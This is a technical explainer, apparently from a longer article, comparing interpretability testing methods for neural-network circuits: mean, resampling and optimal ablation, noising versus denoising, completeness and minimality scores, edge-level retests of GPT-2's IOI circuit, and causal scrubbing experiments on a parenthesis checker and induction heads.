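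Gao and colleagues argue that an unnatural state matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes they ablated. Even then, they expect it to hurt performance much more often than it helps, so it would tend to make a circuit look worse than it is. To address the lost variation, they rely on their check that ablating the circuit destroys performance, which they say reduces the risk without eliminating it.

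In the three-module example, a circuit can pass both tests and still be wrong about which modules the network normally uses. Suppose the proposed circuit is M1 and M3. It passes the first test because M3 takes over when M2 is set to its mean. If the network always needs M1, the circuit also passes the second test, because M2 cannot do the task alone once M1 and M3 are ablated.

Gao and colleagues also think mean ablation finds more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs, but both prompts in a pair use the same name. Patching between them therefore doesn't change it, and a circuit can score well without the part that copies the name. In early experiments they found it much easier to score well with patching, but the resulting circuits were "qualitatively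 unsatisfying". This is a good argument against paired prompts, but it doesn't apply to random resampling, which would change the name too.

Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. That test would require a circuit to keep working when each node outside it is set to any value that node takes on the training data. In early results, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which tries only one value per node. The loss of 0.15 measures the circuit's success at the task. It does not show that the circuit's outputs match the full network's, and they rescaled the circuit's logits before measuring it.

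A replication gives reason to doubt that unnatural states rarely help. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them for tasks such as completing "when leo ran to the beach" with "he". Drori then replaced the pronouns with nonsense answers, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these right, while the real task needed about 10.

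Drori mostly used zero ablation, because it usually gave smaller circuits, so the result does not directly refute a defence of mean ablation. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 more nodes. But the argument that unnatural states usually do harm is about typical ablations, whereas a pruning algorithm tries many combinations and keeps those with helpful side effects. One commenter on Drori's post argued that both zero and mean ablation can remove important nodes whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that the circuit is tested against the worst case.

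### Why resampling usually costs more

Resampling tends to give lower scores than mean ablation. Miller and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in this direction for the IOI circuit when they ablated whole heads. A lower score may mean that resampling revealed a dependence that mean ablation hid, but resampling would lower the score even if there were no such dependence.

Suppose a network's output is s + n, where s and n are independent with mean zero and variances 9 and 1. The correct label is also s + n, so the intact network makes no errors. A researcher proposes that s explains the behaviour and removes n to test this. The loss is the average squared error.

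With mean ablation, the output is s and the error is n. The loss is the variance of n, which is 1. With resampling, the output is s + n′, where n′ comes from another input, and the error is n − n′. Because n and n′ are independent, their variances add, so the loss is 2.

To turn these losses into scores, the researcher calculates the share of a baseline loss that the explanation avoids. The baseline explains nothing. Replacing both s and n with their means gives a baseline loss of 9 + 1 = 10, and resampling both from another input gives 20.

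| Replacement for n | Loss | Score with a baseline of 10 | Score with a baseline of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 90% | 95% |
| Resampling | 2 | 80% | 90% |

With the same baseline of 10, mean ablation gives 90% and resampling gives 80%, although the network, the explanation and the information removed are the same in both cases. If the researcher resamples the baseline as well, resampling also gives 90%, which is the share of the variance that s accounts for. Chan and colleagues use this kind of baseline by shuffling the correct labels among the network's outputs, which gives a loss of 20 in this example.

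The example also suggests why dataset size matters for mean ablation. If the researcher estimates the mean of n from k random inputs, the loss is 1 + 1/k. With one input, this is the same as resampling, and the loss is 2. With seven inputs the loss is 1.14, and with many it approaches 1. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences, which this calculation would predict.

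In a network like this one, where the output is a plain sum and matches the label, removing any group of terms by resampling causes twice the loss that mean ablation does, so both methods rank explanations in the same order. Real networks are not linear, so the two methods can differ on which components matter, as they do for M2.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the network could perform without a component. They want to measure only the harm from deletion, which occurs when a replacement removes information about the input that later parts of the network need. They distinguish this from spoofing, in which the replacement inserts misleading information, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

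Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, gives each its own label with certainty, and depends on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the best possible output is a probability of one half for each label. If the component instead takes the value it has on the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label. Li and Janson measure loss by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss is about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second.

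Their solution is to choose the constant that does the least damage:

a* = arg min over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the network's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output when the constant a replaces the component's activation, and L is the loss between them. The search for the best constant starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. No other total ablation can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because the expected loss of a random replacement that is independent of the input is an average over constants, and the best constant's loss is at least as low as that average. In the s + n example, the best constant is the mean, so deletion accounts for a loss of 1 and the additional 1 from resampling is spoofing.

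Li and Janson compared six replacements on the indirect object identification (IOI) task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. For counterfactual ablation, they took the replacement activations from the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
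|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| Resampling | 0.056 | 17.7% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.041 | 33.0% | 0.83 |
| Mean over counterfactuals | 0.041 | 31.7% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.030 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.004 | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, replacing the mean with a better constant removes two thirds of the loss under mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing caused that part of the loss. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best earlier method where a suitable counterpart exists.

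They then searched for the best circuits under each replacement. With 1,000 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation is designed to give a low loss, so part of this advantage is expected. But it was also at a disadvantage, because it used one constant per component for nearly all token positions while mean ablation used a separate value for each position. The 32% figure is the most informative, because counterfactual ablation removes only some of the information and can leave useful information in place.

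A low loss does not show that the network normally works the way the circuit does. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would be wasteful, but GPT-2's eight Backup Name Mover Heads give reason to doubt this. Optimal ablation would also miss M2 in the three-module network, since replacing M2 with the best constant gives a loss no higher than replacing it with zero. Missing M2 is a mistake if the question is whether the network normally uses it, rather than whether the network could work without it.

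Mueller and colleagues later compared three replacements within one search method, EAP, and scored all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation. For IOI in GPT-2 small, searching with counterfactual ablation gave a CMD of 0.03, far better than 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. For the same task in Qwen-2.5, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively. As with X-Proportion, the test favoured the search that used the same replacement. On the small transformer with a known circuit, where the score depended only on ranking the true edges above the others, means did best at 0.78, followed by optimal constants at 0.77 and counterfactual ablation at 0.73 (higher is better).

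## Which components are replaced, and in which run

Besides a replacement value, every test needs a set of components to overwrite and a prompt to run the network on. The same circuit can pass or fail depending on which components and prompt are chosen. Wang and colleagues got the IOI circuit's 87% by ablating the heads outside the circuit on ordinary prompts. They could instead have ablated the circuit itself, or run the network on corrupted prompts and copied in clean activations.

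### The four designs

Miller and colleagues distinguish the tests by two choices. The researcher can start from a clean run and ablate activations, or start from a corrupted run and restore clean ones. In either case, the replacements can go inside the circuit or in its complement. Each of the four combinations makes a prediction about a correct circuit:

| Starting run | Part overwritten | New values | Prediction |
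|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Circuit | Ablated | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Complement | Ablated | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Circuit | Clean | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Complement | Clean | The behaviour stays absent |

Heimersheim and Nanda call putting corrupted activations into a clean run "noising" and putting clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising". Miller and colleagues summarize seven earlier studies, four of which ablated everything outside the circuit and three of which restored the circuit. No two studies used exactly the same method.

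Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit can give different results. Ablating the complement in a clean run alters the inputs from which circuit components recompute their outputs. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run instead gives each circuit component the output it had in the intact network, which could depend on any earlier component, including those outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues add that the restored signal can flow through connections outside the circuit. Restoring the circuit is therefore usually the easier test to pass.

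### Alternatives, joint requirements and chains

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why the direction of a test matters. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, P and Q. If either one is enough (an OR gate), restoring P in a corrupted run recovers the whole behaviour, but removing P from a clean run has no effect, because Q still works. If the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), restoring P recovers nothing, because Q is still corrupted, but removing P eliminates the behaviour.

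Restoring a component thus tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (networks that score an AI system's answers by how much people would prefer them), labels noising "necessity" and denoising "sufficiency". These labels are accurate but easy to misread, because a component in an OR gate is unnecessary even if the network uses it on every prompt, and one in an AND gate is insufficient even if the behaviour cannot occur without it. Sufficiency is also relative to the corrupted run, which still supplies everything the two prompts have in common.

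A third arrangement is a chain, in which component A feeds component B and B produces the answer. The next table shows how much of the behaviour each test would measure if the proposed circuit left out one of the two components, assuming that each component works either fully or not at all.

| Real structure | Proposed circuit | Clean run, circuit ablated | Clean run, complement ablated | Corrupted run, circuit restored | Corrupted run, complement restored |
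|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Correct | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| P or Q is enough | P | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both P and Q are needed | P | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A feeds B | B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A test reveals the missing component when its result differs from the one in the top row. The usual test, ablating the complement in a clean run, reveals the omission in the AND gate and the chain but misses the one in the OR gate. Restoring the complement in a corrupted run reveals that omission and the chain's, but misses the AND gate's. Using both tests would catch all three omissions, but none of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues summarize restored the complement.

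### Why late heads can recover so much

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Noising one part at a time shows that the behaviour needs both words, as well as the head and the neuron. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron. The neuron's output in the clean run already reflects both words and the head's copying, so restoring that output also restores their effects. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, which can be much smaller than the whole.

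This matters for a recent result on the IOI task. Asiaee calculated recovery scores for sets of heads restored in corrupted runs.

| Heads restored | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 0.959 |
| 9 | 0.970 |
| 11 | 0.971 |
| 13 | 0.972 |

The three heads are name movers. Restoring ten more heads adds only 0.008. Asiaee suggests that returns diminish once the circuit includes the core name movers.

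The three heads probably carry an answer that other heads have helped to compute, rather than computing nearly all of it themselves. The Name Mover Heads come late in the network and rely on the S-Inhibition Heads, which in turn rely on the heads that detect the repeated name. The name movers' clean activations therefore already reflect what these earlier heads computed. Asiaee did not test this interpretation. One test would be to keep only the three heads in a clean run and ablate all the others. If the interpretation is right, the score should fall sharply, because the name movers would no longer receive the signal about which name to avoid.

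Because Asiaee caps each prompt's recovery at 1, the averages also cannot show whether three heads overshoot on some prompts.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads in a clean run, the logit difference fell by only 5%, whereas restoring these heads recovered 96%. The two experiments used different replacement values, so the comparison is rough, but the results are close to the pattern of an OR gate, with the Backup Name Mover Heads providing the alternative route.

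Backup components usually compensate for only part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research on this "Hydra effect" in which other components made up about 70% of a missing contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. The head would still show up in an ablation experiment, but would look less than a third as important as it is.

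### Completeness

Researchers can look for backups by ablating the whole circuit and checking how much of the behaviour is left. Arora and colleagues put this test on the same scale as faithfulness:

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference. M is the intact network, C̄ is the network with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component under study ablated. Ideally, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a more complete circuit has a lower score.

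If the components' contributions added up, the two scores would always sum to 1, and measuring completeness would be pointless. The sum differs from 1 when components interact. Suppose the circuit contains P but not Q. Both scores are 1 if either component is enough on its own, and 0 if both are needed. A sum well above 1 therefore suggests redundancy, and a sum well below 1 suggests that the circuit depends on something outside it.

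The 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement scored nearly perfectly on both faithfulness and completeness. The researchers chose them using 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 others. The completeness score shows that the remaining neurons could not do the task without these 200, which a high faithfulness score alone would not have shown.

The circuits in *Sparse Transformer* are less consistent. The model has five layers and keeps only eight neurons active at a time in each MLP block, which encourages each neuron to specialise. The researchers measured the probability of the expected next word, as a share of its normal value, first with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero and then with the circuit's own neurons set to zero. They wanted a faithfulness of at least 0.95 and a completeness of at most 0.2. With 20 neurons per circuit,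 14 of the 16 circuits met the faithfulness threshold but only 11 met the completeness threshold, and 10 met both. Five of the 16 show how much the results varied:

| Expected word | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| better | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| eat | 1.010 | 0.142 |
| read | 0.976 | 0.378 |
| mirror | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| door | 0.906 | 0.711 |

The prompt for "mirror" was "She brushed her hair and looked in the". Three neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.961, but ablating them left 90.5% of the probability of "mirror". Its completeness score never reached 0.2, even with 50 neurons.

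Redundant pathways are probably part of the explanation, but measuring the effect in probability exaggerates their role. The intact model gave "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Without the three neurons, the probability was about 90%, or odds of about 9 to 1. Ablating the neurons therefore cut the odds roughly a hundredfold, which suggests that the model relies on them.

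A circuit can also score perfectly on both measures while omitting a backup component. Suppose a behaviour needs S together with either P or Q, and the proposed circuit contains P and S but not Q. Keeping only the circuit preserves the behaviour, so faithfulness is 1. Ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, because Q cannot work without S, so completeness is 0. The IOI task has a similar structure, with the S-Inhibition Heads as S, the Name Mover Heads as P and their backups as Q.

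Wang and colleagues' original definition of completeness would catch this mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this definition, the circuit and the full network should behave alike after a researcher ablates any subset of the circuit's components from both. In the example, ablating P alone stops the circuit from working, but the full network still works because it can use Q. The usual completeness test ablates only one subset, the entire circuit. Testing every subset is much harder, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them. Chen and colleagues use the simpler test, partly because testing too few subsets can give unreliable results.

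### Minimality

The full network is perfectly faithful and perfectly complete, so these scores mean little unless the circuit is small. A circuit is minimal if removing any part of it makes it worse. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging performance against size, and consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

The smallest faithful circuit can be incomplete. Chen and colleagues analysed circuits made of AND gates, OR gates and adders (whose inputs each contribute separately). They showed that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every input to the AND gates and adders but only one input to each OR gate. A search for small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to discard backup inputs, and its choice of which equivalent input to keep is arbitrary.

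They derived the reverse rule for completeness, under which the smallest circuit needs every input to an OR gate but only one input to each AND gate. This is right for a single gate. In a larger network, ablating a late bottleneck may destroy the behaviour while removing even fewer components. In the Nobel example, ablating the final neuron is enough, so a circuit containing only that neuron would get a perfect completeness score.

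To test their account, Chen and colleagues ran several search methods on GPT-2 small, once with noising and once with denoising. They classified edges that only noising found as inputs to AND gates, edges that only denoising found as inputs to OR gates, and edges that both found as inputs to adders. They then ablated one or two edges leading into the same component. Ablating one edge did about as much damage as ablating two for the supposed AND gates, but did little damage for the supposed OR gates. These results support the classification, although it leaves out other possible relationships, such as an output that requires exactly one of two inputs to be active.

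On the IOI task, almost all the inputs to each OR gate came from components with the same role, as one would expect if they back each other up. AND gates usually combined components with different roles.

The researchers also combined noising and denoising in a single search. At the same number of edges, ablating the resulting circuits did more damage than ablating circuits found by noising alone, while faithfulness was about the same. They ran each search with 30 random seeds, and the combined search gave more consistent circuits. For one method, at 1,000 edges on the IOI task, pairs of circuits found by noising alone differed on about 90 more edges than pairs found by the combined search. This supports the idea that some of the variation between runs comes from arbitrary choices among backups.

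### Nodes, edges and paths

In node replacement, the researcher replaces a component's output, which usually changes what every later component receives. Edge replacement changes what only one later component receives, by replacing a single term in that component's input and leaving the same term unchanged everywhere else.

Path replacement is even more specific and follows a chain of components from the input to the output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and nearly 10^17 paths through the whole model, compared with roughly 32,000 edges. Miller and colleagues left path replacement out of their experiments because it is often impractical.

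The choice of what to replace can affect which circuits a test distinguishes. Suppose that replacing head A changes the output. A might act entirely through another head, B, or it might affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and amplifies or dampens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing whole nodes does not distinguish these cases. Replacing only the direct connection from A to the output does, because that changes the output only if A acts directly.

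The Nobel example also shows that the two directions of patching require different sets of paths. Restoring two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring back the behaviour. In a clean run, the researcher has to leave three connections intact to preserve the behaviour, including the one from the head to the neuron, so only this test identifies all the connections involved.

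A small set of components can score well even when it is hard to find a small set of edges, the connections between components, that does. Arora and colleagues found that 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly. When they tested edges separately, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, their best method needed about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness above 80%, which is far too many for a person to read.

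### Retesting the IOI circuit

Researchers can also specify the token positions at which a component matters. A test that uses those positions ablates the circuit's own components at all other positions. Wang and colleagues specified both edges and positions for the IOI circuit. Their faithfulness test used the positions, but it kept or ablated whole heads, so it did not check the proposed edges.

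Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with several changes:

| Test of the IOI circuit | Result |
|---|---|
| Whole heads, specified positions, mean ablation | 87% in the original study |
| Edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| No distinction between positions | Consistently lower |
| Edges at the specified positions | Median well over 100% |

Using resampling instead of means lowered the scores, as the last section described. Nothing about the circuit changed between these tests.

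The last row is the most troubling because it comes from the test that best matches the original hypothesis. A score well over 100% means that the proposed circuit's output favors the right name much more strongly than GPT-2's does. The edge test blocks connections between the circuit's heads that are not part of the hypothesis, while keeping whole heads leaves those connections open. Since blocking them raised the score, a plausible explanation is that some of them normally weaken the preference for the right answer. The circuit could then have the right heads but be missing some of the connections between them. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues would have been less confident in the circuit if they had seen scores like these, and might have chosen different edges.

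Miller and colleagues found the same problem outside IOI when they retested a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model made only of attention heads. The researchers who found the circuit had specified edges and positions but tested whole heads at every position. Testing edges gave significantly better results with means than with resampling, so the same circuit could have looked either more or less convincing than in the original study. Enforcing the specified positions gave low scores, which Miller and colleagues interpret as a sign that the heads also matter at other positions.

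Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges when a circuit specifies edges, and enforcing positions when it specifies positions. This is sound advice, because a test should block the routes that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. Following it would not make all scores comparable, since researchers would still have to choose the replacement values and the direction of the test.

### Components that the test leaves alone

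A test can also exempt large parts of the network from ablation, as the IOI test exempted the MLP blocks. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for arithmetic whether a problem appears in symbols, in Python code or in words. They searched the MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards and selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. To test sufficiency, they replaced the other neurons in those layers with averages and left all the attention heads and earlier MLP blocks intact. Keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. Ablating the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while ablating equally large random sets had little effect.

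These results support a claim about only one stage of the computation, because the exempted heads can still bring the numbers to the final position and the early layers can still interpret a word problem. When they report the result, Naganna and colleagues describe the neurons as necessary and sufficient "within the late-layer MLPs". In their conclusion, they omit this limit and call the neurons necessary and sufficient for correct computation, which is more than the test shows.

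The baseline makes the score harder to interpret. Naganna and colleagues set zero at the performance of a network with every attention head and every MLP neuron ablated, but they always leave the attention heads and early layers intact when they test the circuit. For example, suppose the intact network scores 1.0 on the raw measure and the fully ablated network scores 0.2. With only the late MLP neurons ablated, the network scores 0.6, and with the circuit's neurons added back, it scores 0.95. The circuit's faithfulness is then (0.95 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2), or 94%, but a circuit with no neurons would get 50%. The chosen neurons recover 88% of the performance lost by ablating the late neurons. The comparison with random neurons helps because random sets are tested with the same components intact, and the shared neurons consistently score higher.

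Naganna and colleagues also used restoration to study problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Restoring about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while restoring random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activations in the same neurons rather than from different circuits.

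As with the name movers, though, the copied activations may already contain an answer that earlier components helped produce. If an error in an early layer made the model get a word problem wrong, copying late activations from a correct run could still fix the output. The experiment shows that these neurons can carry the right answer to the output in either format, but the original error could have occurred anywhere earlier in the model.

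## Causal scrubbing: testing what each component represents

The tests described so far check whether components matter, but they mostly don't check what those components represent. In the IOI circuit, for example, the Duplicate Token Heads supposedly signal that a name has occurred twice. The circuit would still score 87% if those heads carried some other useful information, because the test keeps whatever they carry.

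*Causal scrubbing*, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also tests these descriptions. If an activation represents only one fact about the input, the researcher should be able to replace it with the activation from any other input that shares that fact without hurting the network's performance. The method makes as many such replacements as the explanation allows, all at once, and measures how well the network still performs.

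### What a hypothesis contains

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph of the network, including the calculation of the loss. The second is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can name, such as whether the first number is greater than 3. The third is a correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a different node of the network. If two nodes are connected in the interpretation, their counterparts in the network must be connected too. Any part of the network without a counterpart is unimportant under the hypothesis.

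The correspondence pairs up nodes but doesn't specify how to translate "yes" or "no" into an activation. The test therefore relies on a weaker claim, that inputs with the same value at a node in the interpretation have interchangeable activations at the paired node in the network.

Researchers may rewrite the network's graph in any way that leaves its output unchanged on every input. For example, they can split an activation into the value they predict and the remaining error, then claim that the error is unimportant. Rewriting the graph lets them test claims about part of an activation, such as one direction in the residual stream.

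### The two kinds of swap

The main example in *Causal scrubbing* is a network whose input is three numbers and a true-or-false label. Components A, B and C read the numbers, component D reads A, B and C, and the loss depends on how well D's output matches the label. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, B represents whether the second does, and D represents whether at least one does. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number are unimportant.

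One kind of swap replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input for which the component's interpreted value is the same. For example, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true". A's activations are interchangeable between them because the first number exceeds 3 in both. B's are not, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. D's are interchangeable because at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 in each input.

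The other kind of swap replaces anything unimportant under the hypothesis with its value from any input. This includes C's activation and the second number in A's input, since under the hypothesis A uses only the first number.

### One pass through the example

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. It picks a random reference input, then draws a random input for D that agrees with the reference on D's value. The input drawn for D becomes the reference for A and B, and the process repeats back to the input. In the pass below, the first two inputs come from *Causal scrubbing* and the rest are invented.

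| Part of the network | What the drawn input must match | Input drawn | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Nothing | (5, 6, 7), true | Supplies the label |
| D | At least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 | (8, 0, 4) | Sets the values that A and B must match |
| A | First number exceeds 3 | (4, 1, 9) | Supplies A's first number, 4 |
| A's other numbers | Nothing | (2, 9, 3) | Supplies 9 and 3 |
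| B | Second number does not exceed 3 | (7, 2, 5) | Supplies B's second number, 2 |
| B's other numbers | Nothing | (6, 8, 1) | Supplies 6 and 1 |
| C | Nothing | (1, 1, 6) | Supplies all of C's numbers |

A therefore runs on (4, 9, 3), B on (6, 2, 1) and C on (1, 1, 6), and D runs on their three activations. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation represents "yes", B's represents "no" and D's represents "yes", which matches the label.

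The network receives none of the reference input's numbers. The reason for the answer has also changed, since both numbers exceed 3 in the reference input but D now receives one "yes" and one "no". The hypothesis allows this because D supposedly represents only whether there is at least one "yes".

Suppose A really checks whether the first number exceeds 4. On (4, 9, 3) its activation means "no", D also outputs "no", and the network gets the answer wrong. The researcher runs many such passes and compares their average loss with the intact network's. Errors like this one raise the loss if the dataset contains inputs whose first number is 4.

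### A copy of the input for every path

The procedure can also be pictured by redrawing the network as a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. A component that feeds two later components appears twice in the tree, and its two copies can run on different inputs. In an IOI test, for example, an S-Inhibition Head that feeds three Name Mover Heads would have a separate copy for each, whereas ordinary node patching sends the same activation to all three Name Mover Heads.

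The tree makes the test thorough but computationally intensive. In the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, one reader asked whether the algorithm would visit a node once for every path to the output, and was told that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### What the random draws preserve

The random draws keep the relationships that the hypothesis names and break all the others. According to the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, each node of the interpretation receives each combination of values as often, over many passes, as it would on real inputs. For example, if both numbers exceed 3 in 30% of the dataset, D receives two "yes" values in 30% of passes. Causal scrubbing uses the most random (maximum-entropy) way of mixing inputs that satisfies this condition.

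Suppose every input in the dataset with 9 as its first number also has 9 as its second. The hypothesis includes only whether each number exceeds 3, so scrubbing breaks the link between the nines. If the network relies on that link, its performance drops, and the researcher learns that the hypothesis is incomplete.

The researcher must still choose how to sample the unimportant activations. Suppose activations R and S are unimportant to one node, and X and Y are unimportant to another. The researcher could take all four from one random input, take R and S from one input and X and Y from another, or take each from a different input. Chan and colleagues consider all three options reasonable and treat them as slightly different hypotheses, because sampling activations separately amounts to claiming that the correlations between them don't matter either.

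By default, causal scrubbing takes the activations for all of a node's unimportant inputs from the same random dataset example. Sampling each activation separately would make the result depend on how the researcher drew the graph, because the same layer can appear as one node or as eight heads. It would also destroy correlations that the network may need and that the researcher did not mean to call unimportant.

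### The parenthesis checker

The first experiment used a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers of two attention heads and is right 99.99% of the time on random strings. The researchers already had a rough hypothesis about how it did this.

They believed the network reads from right to left and tracks the nesting depth, which rises by one at each closing parenthesis and falls by one at each opening one. A string is balanced if the depth never drops below zero and ends at zero. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues split this account into three claims in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer version of the same work. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer.

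1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each represent whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds. Head 2.1 represents whether the depth stays at or above zero. Nothing else that feeds the output directly is important.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first parenthesis's position, where head 0.0 has recorded the proportion of parentheses that are open.
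3. Head 2.1 reads every position, and each position represents whether the depth is below zero at that point.

Even the first claim is demanding. Suppose the reference is the balanced string `(())`. Head 1.0 can run on `())(`, which starts correctly and has two of each kind of parenthesis but is unbalanced. Head 2.1 can run on `()))`, which has too many closing parentheses, although its depth never drops below zero when read from the right. The network should still answer "balanced", even though much of its evidence comes from two unbalanced strings.

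The score is the percentage of the loss recovered, where 100% is the intact network's loss and 0% is its loss when scored against shuffled labels.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

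The full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 different strings in a single pass, 42 of them for head 2.1 alone. Head 2.1 reacts to a problem at any position, so a single string with a problem can make the network wrongly answer "unbalanced". If 2% of the strings that qualify for a given position nevertheless contain something that triggers head 2.1, then 40 independent draws will include at least one such string in 55% of passes. The first version of claim 3 scored only 77%, and most of its errors were of this kind. Chan and colleagues raised the score to 84% by correcting their description of head 0.0, which also gives some attention to earlier positions.

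Two further results show how little a label can affect the score. In an earlier version of claim 1, heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal numbers of open and close parentheses, without checking the first one. This version scored 88%, and Chan and colleagues note that they could not have known from that number that the label was wrong. They also tested whether head 0.0 mattered to heads 1.0 and 2.0 by giving them its output from a random string. The score fell only from 88% to 84%, so most of the 88% is not evidence for the claim about head 0.0. Many features of random strings correlate with being balanced, so a network can do fairly well with several of them scrambled.

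### Induction heads

The second experiment concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier and the text now reads "Durs", an induction head attends to what followed the earlier "urs" and makes "ley" a more likely prediction. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks, and the researchers identified two induction heads in its second layer.

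An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and copies values from the positions that match. In the standard account of induction, the query is just the current token. The key at each earlier position is the token that came before that position, which a previous-token head in the first layer supplies. The value is just the token to copy.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests of this account on text where the latest token is one after which induction tends to help. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with those from another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Each score is the share of this increase that a hypothesis recovers when the queries, keys and values are scrubbed, first separately and then together.

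| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Runs four first-layer heads without scrubbing | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

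Each revision came from a guess about what the previous hypothesis had left out. For example, first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes the token's representation in a predictable way that the induction heads may have learned to expect. The fourth hypothesis in the table scored best, but Chan and colleagues were unhappy with it because it explained little about what the four unscrubbed heads do. Three of them mostly attend to copies of the current token. For the final hypothesis, the researchers claimed that these three heads could be treated as attending only to the current token in forming the queries, and they went back to scrubbing the previous-token head. The score fell to 86%, but this hypothesis was more informative. A further refinement, which distinguished the places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after certain quotation marks,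 scored 89%.

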